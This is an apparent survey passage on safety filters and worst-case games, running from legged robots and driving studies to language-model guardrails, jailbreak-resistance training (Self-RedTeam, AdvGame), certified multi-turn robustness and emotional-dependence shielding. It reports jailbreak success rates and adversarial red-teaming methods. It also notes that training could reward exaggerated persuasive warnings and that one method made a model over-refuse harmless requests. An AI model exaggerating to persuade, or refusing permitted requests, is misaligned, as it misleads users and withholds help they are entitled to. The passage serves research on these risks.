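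Nguyen and colleagues tested the filter on two four-legged robots with different bodies and sensors. Each robot has 12 controls and a state described by 36 numbers, far too many for a grid. Earlier filters for walking robots used simplified models that hold only near a normal gait, so they failed when something knocked the robot out of that gait. The gameplay filter simulates the whole body, using a standard physics engine and the manufacturer's model of the robot. It was trained only in simulation, but it protected the real robots when people tugged at them and on terrain that the simulation didn't include.

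The gameplay monitor doesn't rely on the value network, so an overestimate by the network can't make a dangerous action pass. The monitor also produces a sequence of events that an engineer can inspect, whereas the network outputs only a single number. But it needs a simulator that runs faster than real time. A physics engine works well for a robot. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest the same kind of monitor for chatbots, with a learned adversary supplying pessimistic replies. To look five exchanges ahead, the system would have to generate about ten messages before sending one, and the simulated person would have to respond as a real one might.

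### Last-moment switching and gradual correction

The simplest intervention rule uses the ordinary policy until the state reaches the edge of the safe set, then switches to the fallback. This gives the ordinary policy the most freedom, but the switch can be abrupt. If the ordinary policy keeps heading for the edge, control can also jump back and forth between it and the fallback, which engineers call *chatter*.

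*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) compares safety filters on a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk across a map while a learned adversary disturbed it. Without a filter, the robot stayed safe in only 16% of trials. A filter that switched at the last moment caused chatter that kept the robot from making meaningful progress. A filter that corrected gradually let it walk steadily and kept it safe in all 50 trials. That result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6% against that adversary.

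A gradual filter limits how fast the safety value may fall. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, designed one at Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute for cars that a person drives. Their *human-centred safety filter* picks the action closest to the driver's own among those that satisfy

Q(z, a) ≥ γV(z),

where γ is at least 0 and less than 1. If γ is 0.7 and V is 10, the value may fall no lower than 7 after one step and 4.9 after two, so it approaches 0 but never crosses it. Some action always meets the condition while V is at least 0, because the fallback's action has Q = V.

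The car and the queue show the difference. At 30 metres per second, braking at b metres per second squared changes V at a rate of −30 + 5b. Suppose a gradual filter lets V fall by at most its current size per second, so that at V = 15 it may fall at no more than 15 metres per second. The least braking that each filter requires at that speed is then:

| Spare distance V | Last-moment filter | Gradual filter |
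|---|---|---|
| 30 m | None | None |
| 15 m | None | 3 m/s² |
| 5 m | None | 5 m/s² |
| 0 m | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |

### The driving study

Oh and colleagues tested their filter with 83 people in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator, using a steering wheel and pedals. Participants raced a powerful BMW around the Silverstone circuit against a slower Mazda, which encouraged them to overtake. Leaving the track or touching the other car counted as a failure. Participants acted as the ordinary policy, proposing actions that the filter may correct, rather than as the imagined opponent.

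The team divided participants into groups with similar driving experience. Twenty-nine drove with the human-centred filter, 29 with a last-moment filter and 25 with no filter. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes under their group's condition, then another five without help. Before the middle session, the team told all three groups only that they might receive AI assistance, so that expecting help would affect each group equally. Both filters used the same learned safety value and showed their corrections as arrows on the screen.

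Drivers with the human-centred filter had almost no failures, significantly fewer than drivers without a filter. They also had fewer failures than drivers with the last-moment filter, but that difference could be due to chance, as could the differences in collisions between the groups. One likely reason is that the training treated the other car as part of the environment rather than as an adversary. An adversary could always swerve into the driver's car, so guarding against one would have made overtaking impossible.

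The human-centred filter intervened for more of the driving time than the last-moment filter (30.3% compared with 19.7%), but its corrections were smaller. On a scale where each control runs from −1 to 1, it changed the driver's input by an average of 0.184, compared with 0.305 for the last-moment filter. Drivers using the human-centred filter reported a significantly stronger sense of control and rated the drive as smoother, and the recorded motion was less jerky. These drivers were also more satisfied than either of the other groups.

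Drivers without a filter gave the highest average ratings for control and smoothness, but the difference from the human-centred filter was not statistically significant. Oh and colleagues conclude that the filter doesn't compromise control or smoothness, though with groups this small, the result is compatible with a modest loss. Participants rated the last-moment filter as less predictable than driving unassisted, but answers to the two questions meant to measure predictability were barely consistent with each other.

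The final session hinted at over-reliance on the filter. Drivers who had never had one kept getting faster, while both groups who had just lost theirs slowed down and ended up slightly behind. These differences were not significant either, and five minutes is too short to tell whether a filter stops people from learning.

When the study's filter searched all possible actions for the closest one that the learned value network approved, its safety was unsatisfactory, so the team restricted the search to 2,000 blends of the driver's action and the fallback's. *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn't Drive You Off the Track*, written by d'Oleire Uquillas for Princeton's AI Lab, describes a filter that lets drivers skim the edge but never cross it. That is true of the exact value function, but the evidence for the learned one is a very low failure rate in a simulator.

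### Deciding when to step in

Even a last-moment filter with an exact value function can intervene too late if it checks only the current state. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) points out that the usual guarantee assumes continuous control, whereas real robots update their controls at intervals. Suppose the car travels at 30 metres per second, updates its controls every 0.2 seconds and has 5 metres to spare. The value is positive, so the filter does nothing. If the driver holds the speed, the car travels 6 metres before the next update, by which time the value is −1.

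Engineers often handle this with a hand-tuned safety buffer. Borquez instead calculates how large the buffer must be. For each state, he finds the lowest value of V that could occur within one interval if the ordinary policy and the disturbance both pushed towards danger. The filter takes over as soon as that value is 0 or less. If the car can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, it could lose about 8 metres in 0.2 seconds, so the filter has to act once the spare distance is down to about 8 metres. Standard solvers can do this calculation because it only requires both players to minimise V. Borquez proves that switching early prevents the ordinary policy from jumping into an unsafe state. The proof still relies on the continuous-time guarantee for the fallback, although in practice the fallback also updates at intervals.

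A monitor that checks the state after the proposed action, as in Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem, avoids the problem if its steps match the real interval between updates and it also checks for failures between updates.

Another approach is to design the ordinary policy to account for the filter. Hsu and colleagues describe planners that predict when the filter would intervene and choose a route that avoids triggering it. In one test, a car swerved gently away from a smaller car nudging towards it. This approach reduces abrupt corrections, but the designers of the ordinary policy can no longer ignore safety.

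*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares filters that rely on a prepared fallback by the set of states in which each one stays inactive. A larger set leaves the ordinary policy more freedom, but the policy may still be unable to finish its task, because a filter can allow most actions while blocking the few that the task requires.

Jumping, for example, requires a robot to leave a secure position. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a four-legged robot had to jump across a 25-centimetre gap. A filter that only avoided failure rarely let it complete the jump. A filter that also aimed for the far side often got it across but stopped protecting it on arrival, so it could fall while landing. The study's filter preserved the robot's ability to cross, land and stay safe afterwards. In simulation, it succeeded significantly more often than either of the other two.

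Designers can also make the degree of caution adjustable. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, trained a robot hand to turn and shift objects such as a knife, a wineglass and a lightbulb without dropping them. Their filter adds a learned correction to the hand's movements, and a single setting controls the correction's strength. With motion-capture cameras tracking the object, the filter cut drops from 16 to 4, while the share of target positions reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%. With only a camera on the wrist, the hand had poorer information about the object and the filter was less effective, cutting drops from 88 to 46. A stronger correction can't fully make up for poorer information.

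## Conversations and language-model agents

The full safety game lasts many steps, lets the human take the worst allowable action at each one, and yields a guarantee. Since Bajcsy and Fisac made their proposal, several teams have applied parts of this game to language models, but each has dropped or narrowed at least one of these features. The success rates below are for models from 2023 to 2025, not the stronger ones of late 2026.

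### Recovering instead of refusing

Developers often protect a language model with a *guardrail*, a separate program that checks its inputs or outputs and blocks any that look harmful. Blocking works badly when the model controls something. Pandya and colleagues point out that if a car is heading fast towards an obstacle, an AI that refuses to steer can cause the crash. Their guardrail, ReGuard, substitutes a safer action. It is a safety filter whose monitor and fallback policy are both learned and work from text.

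ReGuard is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from 2024. It learns from simulated interactions with the discounted safety equation, minus the minimum over human actions. For each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, it estimates the lowest safety margin that would follow. At run time it combines this estimate with the original model's preferences, so that the text stays fluent:

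probability of a token ∝ exp( (b + wQ) / T ).

Here b is the original model's score for the token, Q is the safety estimate, w is the weight on safety, and T controls how random the choice is. With w = 2 and T = 1, a token whose safety estimate is higher by 1 becomes about 7.4 times as likely.

In the first experiment, a language model steered a simulated car past obstacles. At each step it read a description of the car's position and surroundings, then chose to turn left, turn right or go straight. ReGuard reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A comparison system with direct access to the simulator's state reached the goal in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%, so working from text lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. General-purpose models that received only instructions did much worse, with GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, succeeding in 39.5% of runs and GPT-4o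 in 31.7%.

ReGuard's monitor overestimated how often its fallback would succeed. It flagged only 56% of the actions after which the fallback failed, and it almost never rejected an action from which the best available driver could have recovered. In effect, the monitor predicted whether an excellent driver could still avoid a crash, rather than whether ReGuard could. The filter theorem doesn't apply here because it requires a monitor that is accurate about the fallback the system will actually use.

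The team also trained a conventional guardrail that predicted only whether the next action would cause an immediate crash, and stopped the simulation if so. It had the lowest failure rate because the run ended before the car hit anything, but the car reached its goal no more often than without a guardrail. Pairing this monitor with a recovery policy barely helped. The policy had succeeded in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way, but the monitor activated it only when a crash was already unavoidable. ReGuard learned its monitor and fallback together, and a single copy improved the success rate of all three language models it protected.

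In the second experiment, an agent on a shopping site had to bring an over-budget cart down to $50 or less by removing at most five items before checkout. Suppose the cart totals $105 and its five most expensive items cost $12 each. Removing all five leaves $45. If the agent first removes a $2 item, the lowest total it can still reach is $55, so it is certain to fail even though it has four removals left. ReGuard stayed within budget on seven of the eight carts, as did GPT-4o, while the original Llama-3.2-1B did so on five. With so few carts, the improvement could easily be due to chance.

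In the third experiment, the AI gave advice to a driver, played by Llama-3.1-8B. One version of the driver had no special instructions. The other, called "urgent", followed advice only if convinced that it was particularly urgent.

| Simulated driver | Comparison | Success before | Success with ReGuard | Failure before | Failure with ReGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | Original model advises at every step | 82.4% | 84.9% | 16.6% | 15.1% |
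| Urgent | Original model advises at every step | 42.9% | 53.3% | 56.7% | 46.5% |
| No instructions | Driver alone; ReGuard advises only when it sees danger | 44.9% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 25.4% |
| Urgent | Driver alone; ReGuard advises only when it sees danger | 26.4% | 41.6% | 67.8% | 57.1% |

The prompt already gave ReGuard the correct manoeuvre, so this experiment measured how well it could persuade drivers. With the urgent driver, ReGuard stressed the danger and put the recommended action in capital letters. The safety margin measures only the distance to obstacles and the road's edge, so training would reward an exaggerated warning as much as an honest one if both had the same effect.

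Neither driver is an adversary. If the designer allowed the driver to ignore all advice, no wording could help, and V would be negative wherever the driver could crash. A game about advice therefore needs an assumption about which warnings people heed, and the gap between the two drivers suggests how much the result depends on that assumption. ReGuard also needs a simulator that reliably detects whether harm occurred, which Pandya and colleagues describe as an open problem for many uses of agents.

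### Predicting harm from a model's internal state

Other methods treat the writing of a single reply as the process to control. In Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, each new token is one step and the state is a list of numbers that the language model computes for the latest token. An offensive-language classifier supplies the margin, which is 0.5 minus the probability that the text so far is offensive. A separate network then learns

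V(z) = min over the remaining tokens of ℓ(z).

This formula has no maximum over AI actions or minimum over human ones. The language model always picks its most likely next token, so only one continuation is possible, and V forecasts the worst point of that continuation. A negative value means that the reply will become offensive if nothing intervenes, whereas in the safety game it means that no AI policy can rule out failure.

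When V falls below a threshold, the method, BRT-Align, tries small random changes to the internal state and keeps the one with the highest value. Karnik and Bansal tested it on five open models released between 2023 and 2025. On Llama-2-7B, the monitor flagged 98% of the replies that would turn out offensive and passed 75% of the others. Across the five models, its first alarm came after an average of 7 to 12 tokens. For prompts that had led to offensive replies, steering made 54% (Falcon-7B) to 85% (Qwen2-1.5B) of the replies inoffensive.

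The same classifier supplied the training signal and judged the results, so these figures show that steering satisfies the classifier. Some steered replies made little sense, such as one that invited the reader to imagine being in the shoes of a snowstorm. The person's only input is the opening prompt, and Karnik and Bansal have not tested the method against people who adapt to it.

*Barrier functions* extend this kind of monitoring to whole conversations. A barrier function is positive in the region where the designer wants the system to stay, and a filter uses it to keep the system from leaving, much as the gradual filters for cars did. Hanjiang Hu, Alexander Robey and Changliu Liu trained a neural network as a barrier function for dialogue. It scores the conversation so far and filters out replies when the conversation drifts towards harm.

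Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) tested this filter independently in *TRACE*, comparing it with their own defence. They used seven automated methods of *jailbreaking*, or manipulating a model into producing content that it should refuse, and each method spread its attempt over several messages. On average, the attempts succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 74.9% of the time without the filter and 50.6% with it. Two of the methods succeeded only 7.5% of the time against the filter, but the most successful one still succeeded 87.4% of the time, down from 98.3%. An attacker who can choose the method will choose that one, so in a worst-case analysis the filter lowers the success rate by about 11 percentage points, rather than the average of 24. The filter also reduced the share of harmless questions on sensitive topics that the model answered fully, from 93.0% to 87.5%.

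### A zero-sum game of one exchange

Self-RedTeam, a training method from *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), includes the adversary that ReGuard and BRT-Align lack. However, it covers only one exchange, whereas they look many steps ahead. A single language model plays both sides, writing a prompt x as the attacker and a reply y as the defender. A scoring model then gives the pair a number r(x, y) between −1 and 1, with −1 for an unsafe reply and at least 0 for a safe one. The defender is trained to raise this score and the attacker to lower it.

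The human moves first and the AI responds, which reverses the order of the usual safety game. The game then ends, so what the person does with the reply doesn't affect the score. A chatbot that told a child to fetch any bowl would therefore get a perfect score.

The method's theoretical basis is a theorem about its *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. The theorem states that at equilibrium the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe. It assumes that a refusal always scores 0, being safe but unhelpful. Let v be the average score at equilibrium and y*(x) the defender's reply to x. The proof has two steps:

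1. The defender could switch to refusing everything, which would score 0. At equilibrium no switch can raise its score, so v ≥ 0.
2. The attacker could switch to sending the same prompt x every time, which would score r(x, y*(x)). At equilibrium no switch can lower the score, so r(x, y*(x)) ≥ v.

Together these give r(x, y*(x)) ≥ v ≥ 0 for every x. An unsafe reply would score −1, so every reply is safe.

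Refusal is assumed here to be always available and always safe, like the fallback policy in the filter theorem. That assumption suits a single exchange in which only the text of the reply can do harm. It fails in longer interactions. For example, if a child who has already started the microwave asks what the sparks mean, refusing to answer could leave the child in danger.

The proof also treats the reply to each prompt as fixed, whereas language models usually pick their words partly at random. With random replies, the same argument shows only that the *average* score for each prompt is at least 0. For example, a defender that answered a prompt helpfully (score 1) 60% of the time and harmfully (score −1) 40% of the time would average 0.2 and satisfy this condition. At equilibrium, the defender could answer this way only on prompts that the attacker never sends. Averaging over observations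 created the same problem in the Isaacs equation.

Liu and colleagues make clear that the theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training reaches one, and nothing else guarantees it either. "Safe" also means that the scoring model rates a reply as safe, so a harmful reply that it misclassifies doesn't count as a failure.

The premise about refusal is harder to justify, because a defender trained on it alone could win by refusing every request. To prevent this, half the starting prompts are harmless, and the actual rewards penalise refusing them. The defender gains h for a harmless reply and loses h for a harmful one. It also gains c for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses c for doing the opposite. Refusing a harmless request therefore scores h − c, and giving a harmful answer to one scores c − h. The theorem applies only if the first score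 is at least 0 and the second is negative, so h must be larger than c.

An appendix to the paper offers another way to reconcile the theorem with the training rewards. It describes a game whose rules forbid the defender from refusing harmless requests, and states that the theorem still applies. But the first step of the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the new rules exclude. The proof would instead need a defender that always refuses harmful requests and always answers harmless ones safely, which is the kind of defender the training is meant to produce.

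In practice, Self-RedTeam makes models harder to attack but leaves them far from the theorem's ideal. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on three models from 2024, first with single prompts disguised to look acceptable and then with an automated attacker that plans over several messages:

| Model | Disguised prompts, before | Disguised prompts, after | Several messages, before | Several messages, after |
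|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% | 53.9% | 88% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 48.9% | 88% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% | 37.2% | 76% | 66% |

The defender learned to reply harmlessly to nearly all of its own attacker's prompts. The benchmark attacks still succeeded often, so the trained attacker must have missed many weaknesses. The two larger models improved less against longer attacks, which is unsurprising because the game contains no second message.

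Training both sides together helped. On Qwen2.5-14B, disguised prompts succeeded 50.5% of the time against a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks, compared with 37.2% for Self-RedTeam. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86% of its attempts, while the Self-RedTeam attacker used no tactic in more than 30%. The gains don't seem to come merely from overfitting to the scoring model. When the team trained Qwen2.5-7B with a different scoring model, the original one still rated the result as safer than the untrained version.

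### Attackers with goals of their own

In a zero-sum game, the attacker gains whenever the defender does badly, even if the output is harmless. It can therefore succeed by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, see this as a reason to abandon the zero-sum design. They argue that the attacker's task becomes too easy, and that training against such an attacker doesn't produce a robust defender.

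In AdvGame, the attacker tries to make the defender mistake harmful requests for harmless ones, or the reverse. It is rewarded when the defender complies with a harmful request or declines a harmless one, and it earns nothing if the defender responds with gibberish. The two players' rewards are no longer exact opposites, so the game isn't zero-sum.

AdvGame also uses separate models for the two players. Paulus and colleagues argue that a shared model receives conflicting training signals and may, for example, start refusing to write attacks. They add that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is therefore unsafe as a defender. AdvGame's judge picks the better of two replies, because language models compare replies more reliably than they assign numerical scores.

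The following table shows attack success rates on two models from 2024. The fixed prompts come from the same collection as the disguised prompts above, but a different judge assessed the replies and counted fewer attacks as successful, so the figures in the two tables are not directly comparable:

| Model | Attack | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed disguised prompts | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
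| Qwen2.5-7B | Automated rewording | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Search using the model's internals | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed disguised prompts | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Automated rewording | 42.5% | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Search using the model's internals | 42.8% | 25.3% | 24.4% |

AdvGame has a large advantage against attacks written in ordinary language, which it was designed to resist, but no clear advantage against the third kind, which often produces unreadable text. It also made Llama-3.1-8B overcautious. The model answered 69.9% of harmless requests that superficially resembled harmful ones, down from 98.8%. Self-RedTeam lowered this share to 72.8%.

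These results don't isolate the effect of leaving the zero-sum game, since AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in several ways. Paulus and colleagues removed some of AdvGame's features one at a time and measured the success rate of the fixed disguised prompts, which was 8.5% for the full method. The rate was 16.6% with an attacker that never learned to attack better, 30.8% with a judge that scored replies individually, and 49.5% when the newest version of each model, rather than a running average of recent versions, generated the training examples. The adaptive attacker helped, but the judge and the averaging mattered more on this test.

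In theory, the attacker's exact goal may matter less than it seems. Paulus and colleagues note that because the defender sees the prompt before replying, the ideal defender gives the best reply to each prompt, whatever the attacker's policy. The attacker is still useful in training because no model can practise on every prompt, and the attacker determines which ones come up. In a longer conversation, the best reply does depend on the attacker's policy, because each reply changes what the person may do next.

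The second step of the Self-RedTeam proof does not hold for AdvGame. That step requires the attacker to minimise the defender's score, which makes the equilibrium score a lower bound for every prompt. An AdvGame attacker may not use a damaging prompt if the prompt does poorly on another of the attacker's objectives.

### Certifying a conversation turn by turn

A different team, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, keeps all three parts of the game in some form. They consider a conversation of k turns in which an adversary reads everything said so far before choosing each message. They define

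Cₖ = min over adversaries of P(the conversation is safe after every one of the k turns),

and look for a number that Cₖ can't fall below. The probability comes from the randomness of the model's replies. Unlike the safety value function, this definition has no maximum over AI policies, so it measures the safety of an existing model and doesn't find a better way for the model to behave.

The simplest bound uses the worst single turn. Let p be the lowest probability, over all safe states and all allowed messages, that the conversation is still safe one turn later. However the conversation has gone, the next turn preserves safety with probability at least p, so

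Cₖ ≥ pᵏ.

With p = 0.95, this bound falls to 0.60 after 10 turns, 0.36 after 20 and 0.08 after 50. The conversation would have to end after two turns to guarantee a 90% chance of safety.

Sorting conversations into groups with similar content and certifying each group separately can improve the bound. Most turns stay within a group and are relatively safe, while moves between groups are riskier. In one of the paper's examples, staying in a group is safe with probability 0.98 and moving is safe with probability 0.7. A 20-turn conversation with three moves then has a bound of 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³ ≈ 0.24. With only a worst-case figure of 0.9 per turn, the bound would be 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. The improvement depends on the person changing the subject only three times.

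A second proposed improvement uses what Liu and colleagues call *safety persistence*, the probability β that a turn leaves the conversation safe and preserves most of its safety margin. The bound becomes βᵏ, which is better than pᵏ if β is larger than p. But remaining safe with most of the margin intact can't be more likely than remaining safe at all, so β can exceed p only when p is an underestimate or β an overestimate. In the experiments, β was estimated by sampling. Both improved bounds still shrink exponentially with the number of turns. Liu and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for some systems, such as one in which every turn carries the same independent risk.

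Here are the certified bounds for four of the six models tested, alongside how often each stayed safe in 100 trials against a simulated attacker that escalated gradually:

| Model | Certified, 5 turns | Observed, 5 turns | Certified, 10 turns | Observed, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 55% | 78% | 32% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 51% | 74% | 28% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 44% | 65% | 22% | 49% |
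| Llama-2-7B (2023) | 36% | 55% | 13% | 38% |

Even for GPT-4o, the certificate allows failure in 68% of ten-turn conversations. The observed figures are higher, but they don't confirm the certificate, because the simulated attacker used messages the certificate doesn't cover.

The certificate covers only messages within a small *edit distance* of a reference message, which in the main experiments meant up to five inserted, deleted or changed characters. In the safety game, D(z) therefore contains one expected message and its near-misspellings. Five edits can turn "yes" into "no" or "metal" into "glass", but they can't turn a question about popcorn into one about soup, or produce a longer message that reveals a misunderstanding. The model also leaves out actions away from the keyboard, such as putting a bowl in the microwave.

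Liu and colleagues say their framework could use a broader set, such as all messages with a similar meaning, if there were a way to certify a single turn against that set. A broader set can only lower p, and small reductions compound over turns. If p fell from 0.95 to 0.90, the simple ten-turn bound would fall from 0.60 to 0.35.

### Emotional dependence and uncertain users

Some harms from chatbots build up over many conversations without any hostile message or any reply that looks harmful on its own. Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, study one such harm, emotional dependence, and describe a person's relationship with a chatbot in five stages. The person first uses the chatbot as a tool, then attributes feelings to it, adapts their behaviour to it, and becomes attached to it in daily life. In the final stage,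 which counts as failure, the chatbot displaces the person's human relationships.

At each turn the AI chooses one of five kinds of reply, ranging from reinforcing companionship to directing the person towards other people. It can't observe the stage directly, so it keeps a probability for each stage and updates these from cues in the person's messages. It also doesn't know how susceptible the person is. It therefore considers a set Θ of candidate user models, each with its own probabilities of moving between stages. A reply a is allowed if

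max over plans q that start with a, min over θ in Θ, of P_θ(no failure in the next L turns under q) ≥ 1 − δ.

A plan is a sequence of reply types, followed by the most protective type for the rest of the L turns. The AI gives only the first reply and then plans again.

Suppose there are two candidate models of the user, one resilient and one susceptible, and δ is 0.05, so the chance of avoiding failure must be at least 95%. The best plan that starts with a warm, companionable reply has a 99% chance of avoiding failure with the resilient user and 93% with the susceptible one. The best plan that starts with a neutral reply has chances of 99% and 97%, so only the neutral reply is allowed. Because the maximum comes first, the same plan has to work for both users, as in the definition of the safe set.

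The minimum in this formula represents uncertainty about the user rather than hostility, although it has the same form as a game against an adversary. Each model θ describes a user whose relationship with the chatbot changes partly by chance, and none of these users is trying to become dependent. The unknown θ also stays fixed throughout the plan, whereas an adversary in the usual game could behave like the resilient user until the AI became less cautious and then like the susceptible one. Fixing θ avoids the excessive pessimism that Mitchell and colleagues warned about with steady winds, but the resulting bound doesn't cover someone whose susceptibility changes, for instance after a bereavement.

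Checking all 78,125 possible plans of seven replies would be slow. Picano and Niyato assume that one type of reply is the most protective at every stage and for every candidate user, and that being at a higher stage never makes later escalation less likely. The safest way to complete any partial plan is then to repeat the protective reply, so the program needs to check only that completion. A neural network chooses among the allowed replies, favouring those that leave open the most plausible, safe and useful continuations.

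The simulations covered three types of user, with 200 conversations of 30 turns each. Choosing the reply with the highest immediate helpfulness score led to failure in 99.8% of conversations. The main alternative to the planner was a filter that remembers the conversation but looks only one turn ahead. The table compares the two with δ = 0.05 and a safety check covering eight turns. In each pair of rows, the filter's threshold makes it about as helpful as the planner.

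| Method | Failure, protective replies effective | Helpfulness | Failure, protective replies weaker | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, 2 replies ahead | 2.7% | 0.670 | 2.7% | 0.625 |
| One-turn filter | 3.3% | 0.675 | 17.8% | 0.629 |
| Planner, 7 replies ahead | 0.2% | 0.624 | 0.2% | 0.619 |
| One-turn filter, stricter | 0.5% | 0.619 | 9.0% | 0.616 |

When a protective reply can easily reverse an escalation, the simple filter does almost as well, because it can safely wait. When protective replies are weaker, the filter lets the relationship reach a stage from which the person is unlikely to return. Always choosing the safest plan led to no failures in the simulations, but its helpfulness was only about 0.25 when protective replies were effective.

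The bound covers only the next eight turns, so the allowed risk can add up over the whole relationship. Even if a reply passes the check at one turn, every reply may fail it at the next, because new messages can change the AI's estimate of the stage. With two-reply plans and effective protective replies, about 5% of turns had no reply that passed. The filter theorem rules this out for systems that meet its premises, but those premises don't allow a failure rate.

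The simulated users are based on limited evidence. Some of the numbers come from summaries of real conversations, including the estimate that a reinforcing reply makes escalation 7.4 times as likely as a neutral one. Picano and Niyato found no published figure for how often people escalate after a neutral reply, so they set it at 6% per turn and adjusted it for each type of user. The candidate models differ from these values by at most 25%, so the set wouldn't cover real people if the errors were larger than that. The system also learned to recognise the stages from messages written by a language model. Even in the simulation, the AI's best guess of the stage was wrong in 44% of turns. Picano and Niyato checked the recognition of cues on 177 real messages, but single messages can't show how a relationship develops. They conclude that the model still needs testing on data that follow real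 users over time.

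## What guarding against the worst case costs, and the alternatives

### The frozen robot

Suppose a delivery robot is crossing a busy canteen. It reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and anyone nearby might step towards it at 1.5 metres per second. If a person is half a metre ahead, the robot can go no faster than 0.2 metres per second and still be sure of stopping before they touch. At that speed it takes 0.3 seconds to stop, during which the person could cover 45 centimetres and the robot covers 5. If the person is only 30 centimetres away, the robot can't move at all.

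*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes planners that classify every way forward as unsafe once a crowd is complex enough, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. A worst-case planner runs into it when someone may step into the robot's way at any moment, the robot can't always stop in time, and the robot must never take an action that could lead to a collision under any human behaviour the planner allows for.

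The usual response is to weaken the first premise by assuming a tighter bound on people's behaviour. If people that close never step towards the robot at more than 0.5 metres per second, it can travel at about 0.65 metres per second. In the roundabout simulations by Tian and colleagues, the adaptive bound raised the robot's score for its own driving by about 28% with drivers who fitted the model. But a tighter bound also narrows the guarantee, which in the canteen no longer covers a child who runs at the robot. A safety filter frees the robot from always seeking the largest margin, but it still blocks every movement if every movement is unsafe.

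Better predictions of each person's path don't always help either. Trautman shows that a robot can freeze even when it knows exactly where everyone intends to walk. A group walking shoulder to shoulder leaves no gap, so a robot that treats their paths as fixed has to go round them. But people move aside for one another, so a gap opens only once the robot approaches.

Trautman tested this in a university dining hall over 488 runs. A planner that modelled people as making room for the robot did about as well as a human operator driving it remotely, at crowd densities approaching one person per square metre. (*Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), the journal version, gives 0.8.) A planner that didn't model this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In one run, a robot without a model of cooperation hit a wall while moving out of people's way, so too much caution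 can cause collisions as well as delays. However, neither planner solved a worst-case game, and a robot that relies on people making room has no safety guarantee around someone who may not notice it, such as a person looking at a phone.

Some overcaution comes from poor information rather than pessimism about people. Nobody was in the way in the simulated maze that Mootz and colleagues used, yet with one of their filters the ball stopped in 61% of runs and reached its goal in only 39%. In Hu's example of the fallen cyclist, the car might reach its 99.9% success rate only by always stopping and waiting for the person to move. Hu proposes that robots learn about people's intentions during the interaction, which shrinks the set of behaviours they must guard against. This works when there is time to learn. If a person really might step out and the robot couldn't stop in time, it must either forgo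 the movement or make it without a safety guarantee.

### People who learn that the machine will yield

People may behave differently when they know a machine is cautious, which the analysis so far has left out. A pedestrian who knows that a car will always stop has a reason to step in front of it. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* explains this with expected utility. The pedestrian weighs the time saved by stepping out against the harm of being hit, multiplied by its probability. If that probability is zero, the expected harm is zero, however severe the injury would be.

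Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans*, built an evolutionary game around this idea. In such a game, members of a large population gradually switch to whichever strategy has been scoring higher. Each time a human driver and an automated vehicle meet on a narrow road, each either yields or pushes ahead. Drivers care about their own progress and ignore the small risk of a crash. In one version, a driver who meets a yielding vehicle scores 66 for yielding and 97 for pushing ahead. If the vehicle always yields, as worst-case control requires, the share of drivers who yield falls to zero.

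Whether this is dangerous depends on the road. Zhang and colleagues simulated four types of interaction. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the lowest risk that any fixed rate of yielding can maintain once drivers have adapted:

| Type and typical example | Crashes per 100,000 meetings if both yield | If only the vehicle yields | Lowest sustainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: junction with stop signs | 78 | 109 | 86 |
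| B: narrow road with falling rocks | 147 | 134 | 134 |
| C: ordinary lane change | 58 | 73 | 73 |
| D: high-speed lane change | 57 | 44 | 44 |

In type A, worst-case control is less safe than simply yielding about 74% of the time. At that rate, pushy drivers meet enough pushy vehicles that they would do at least as well by yielding. The method of Zhang and colleagues keeps the vehicles near this rate and makes them yield slightly less whenever drivers become pushier. In type C, yielding at a set rate is also safer than worst-case control, but by only 0.3%, and the vehicle would have to yield in fewer than 2% of meetings. In types B and D, always yielding is the safest policy because a meeting is less risky when only one side yields. On the narrow road, the two sides then settle who goes first more quickly. In the high-speed lane change, slowing down among fast traffic can make a crash more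 likely.

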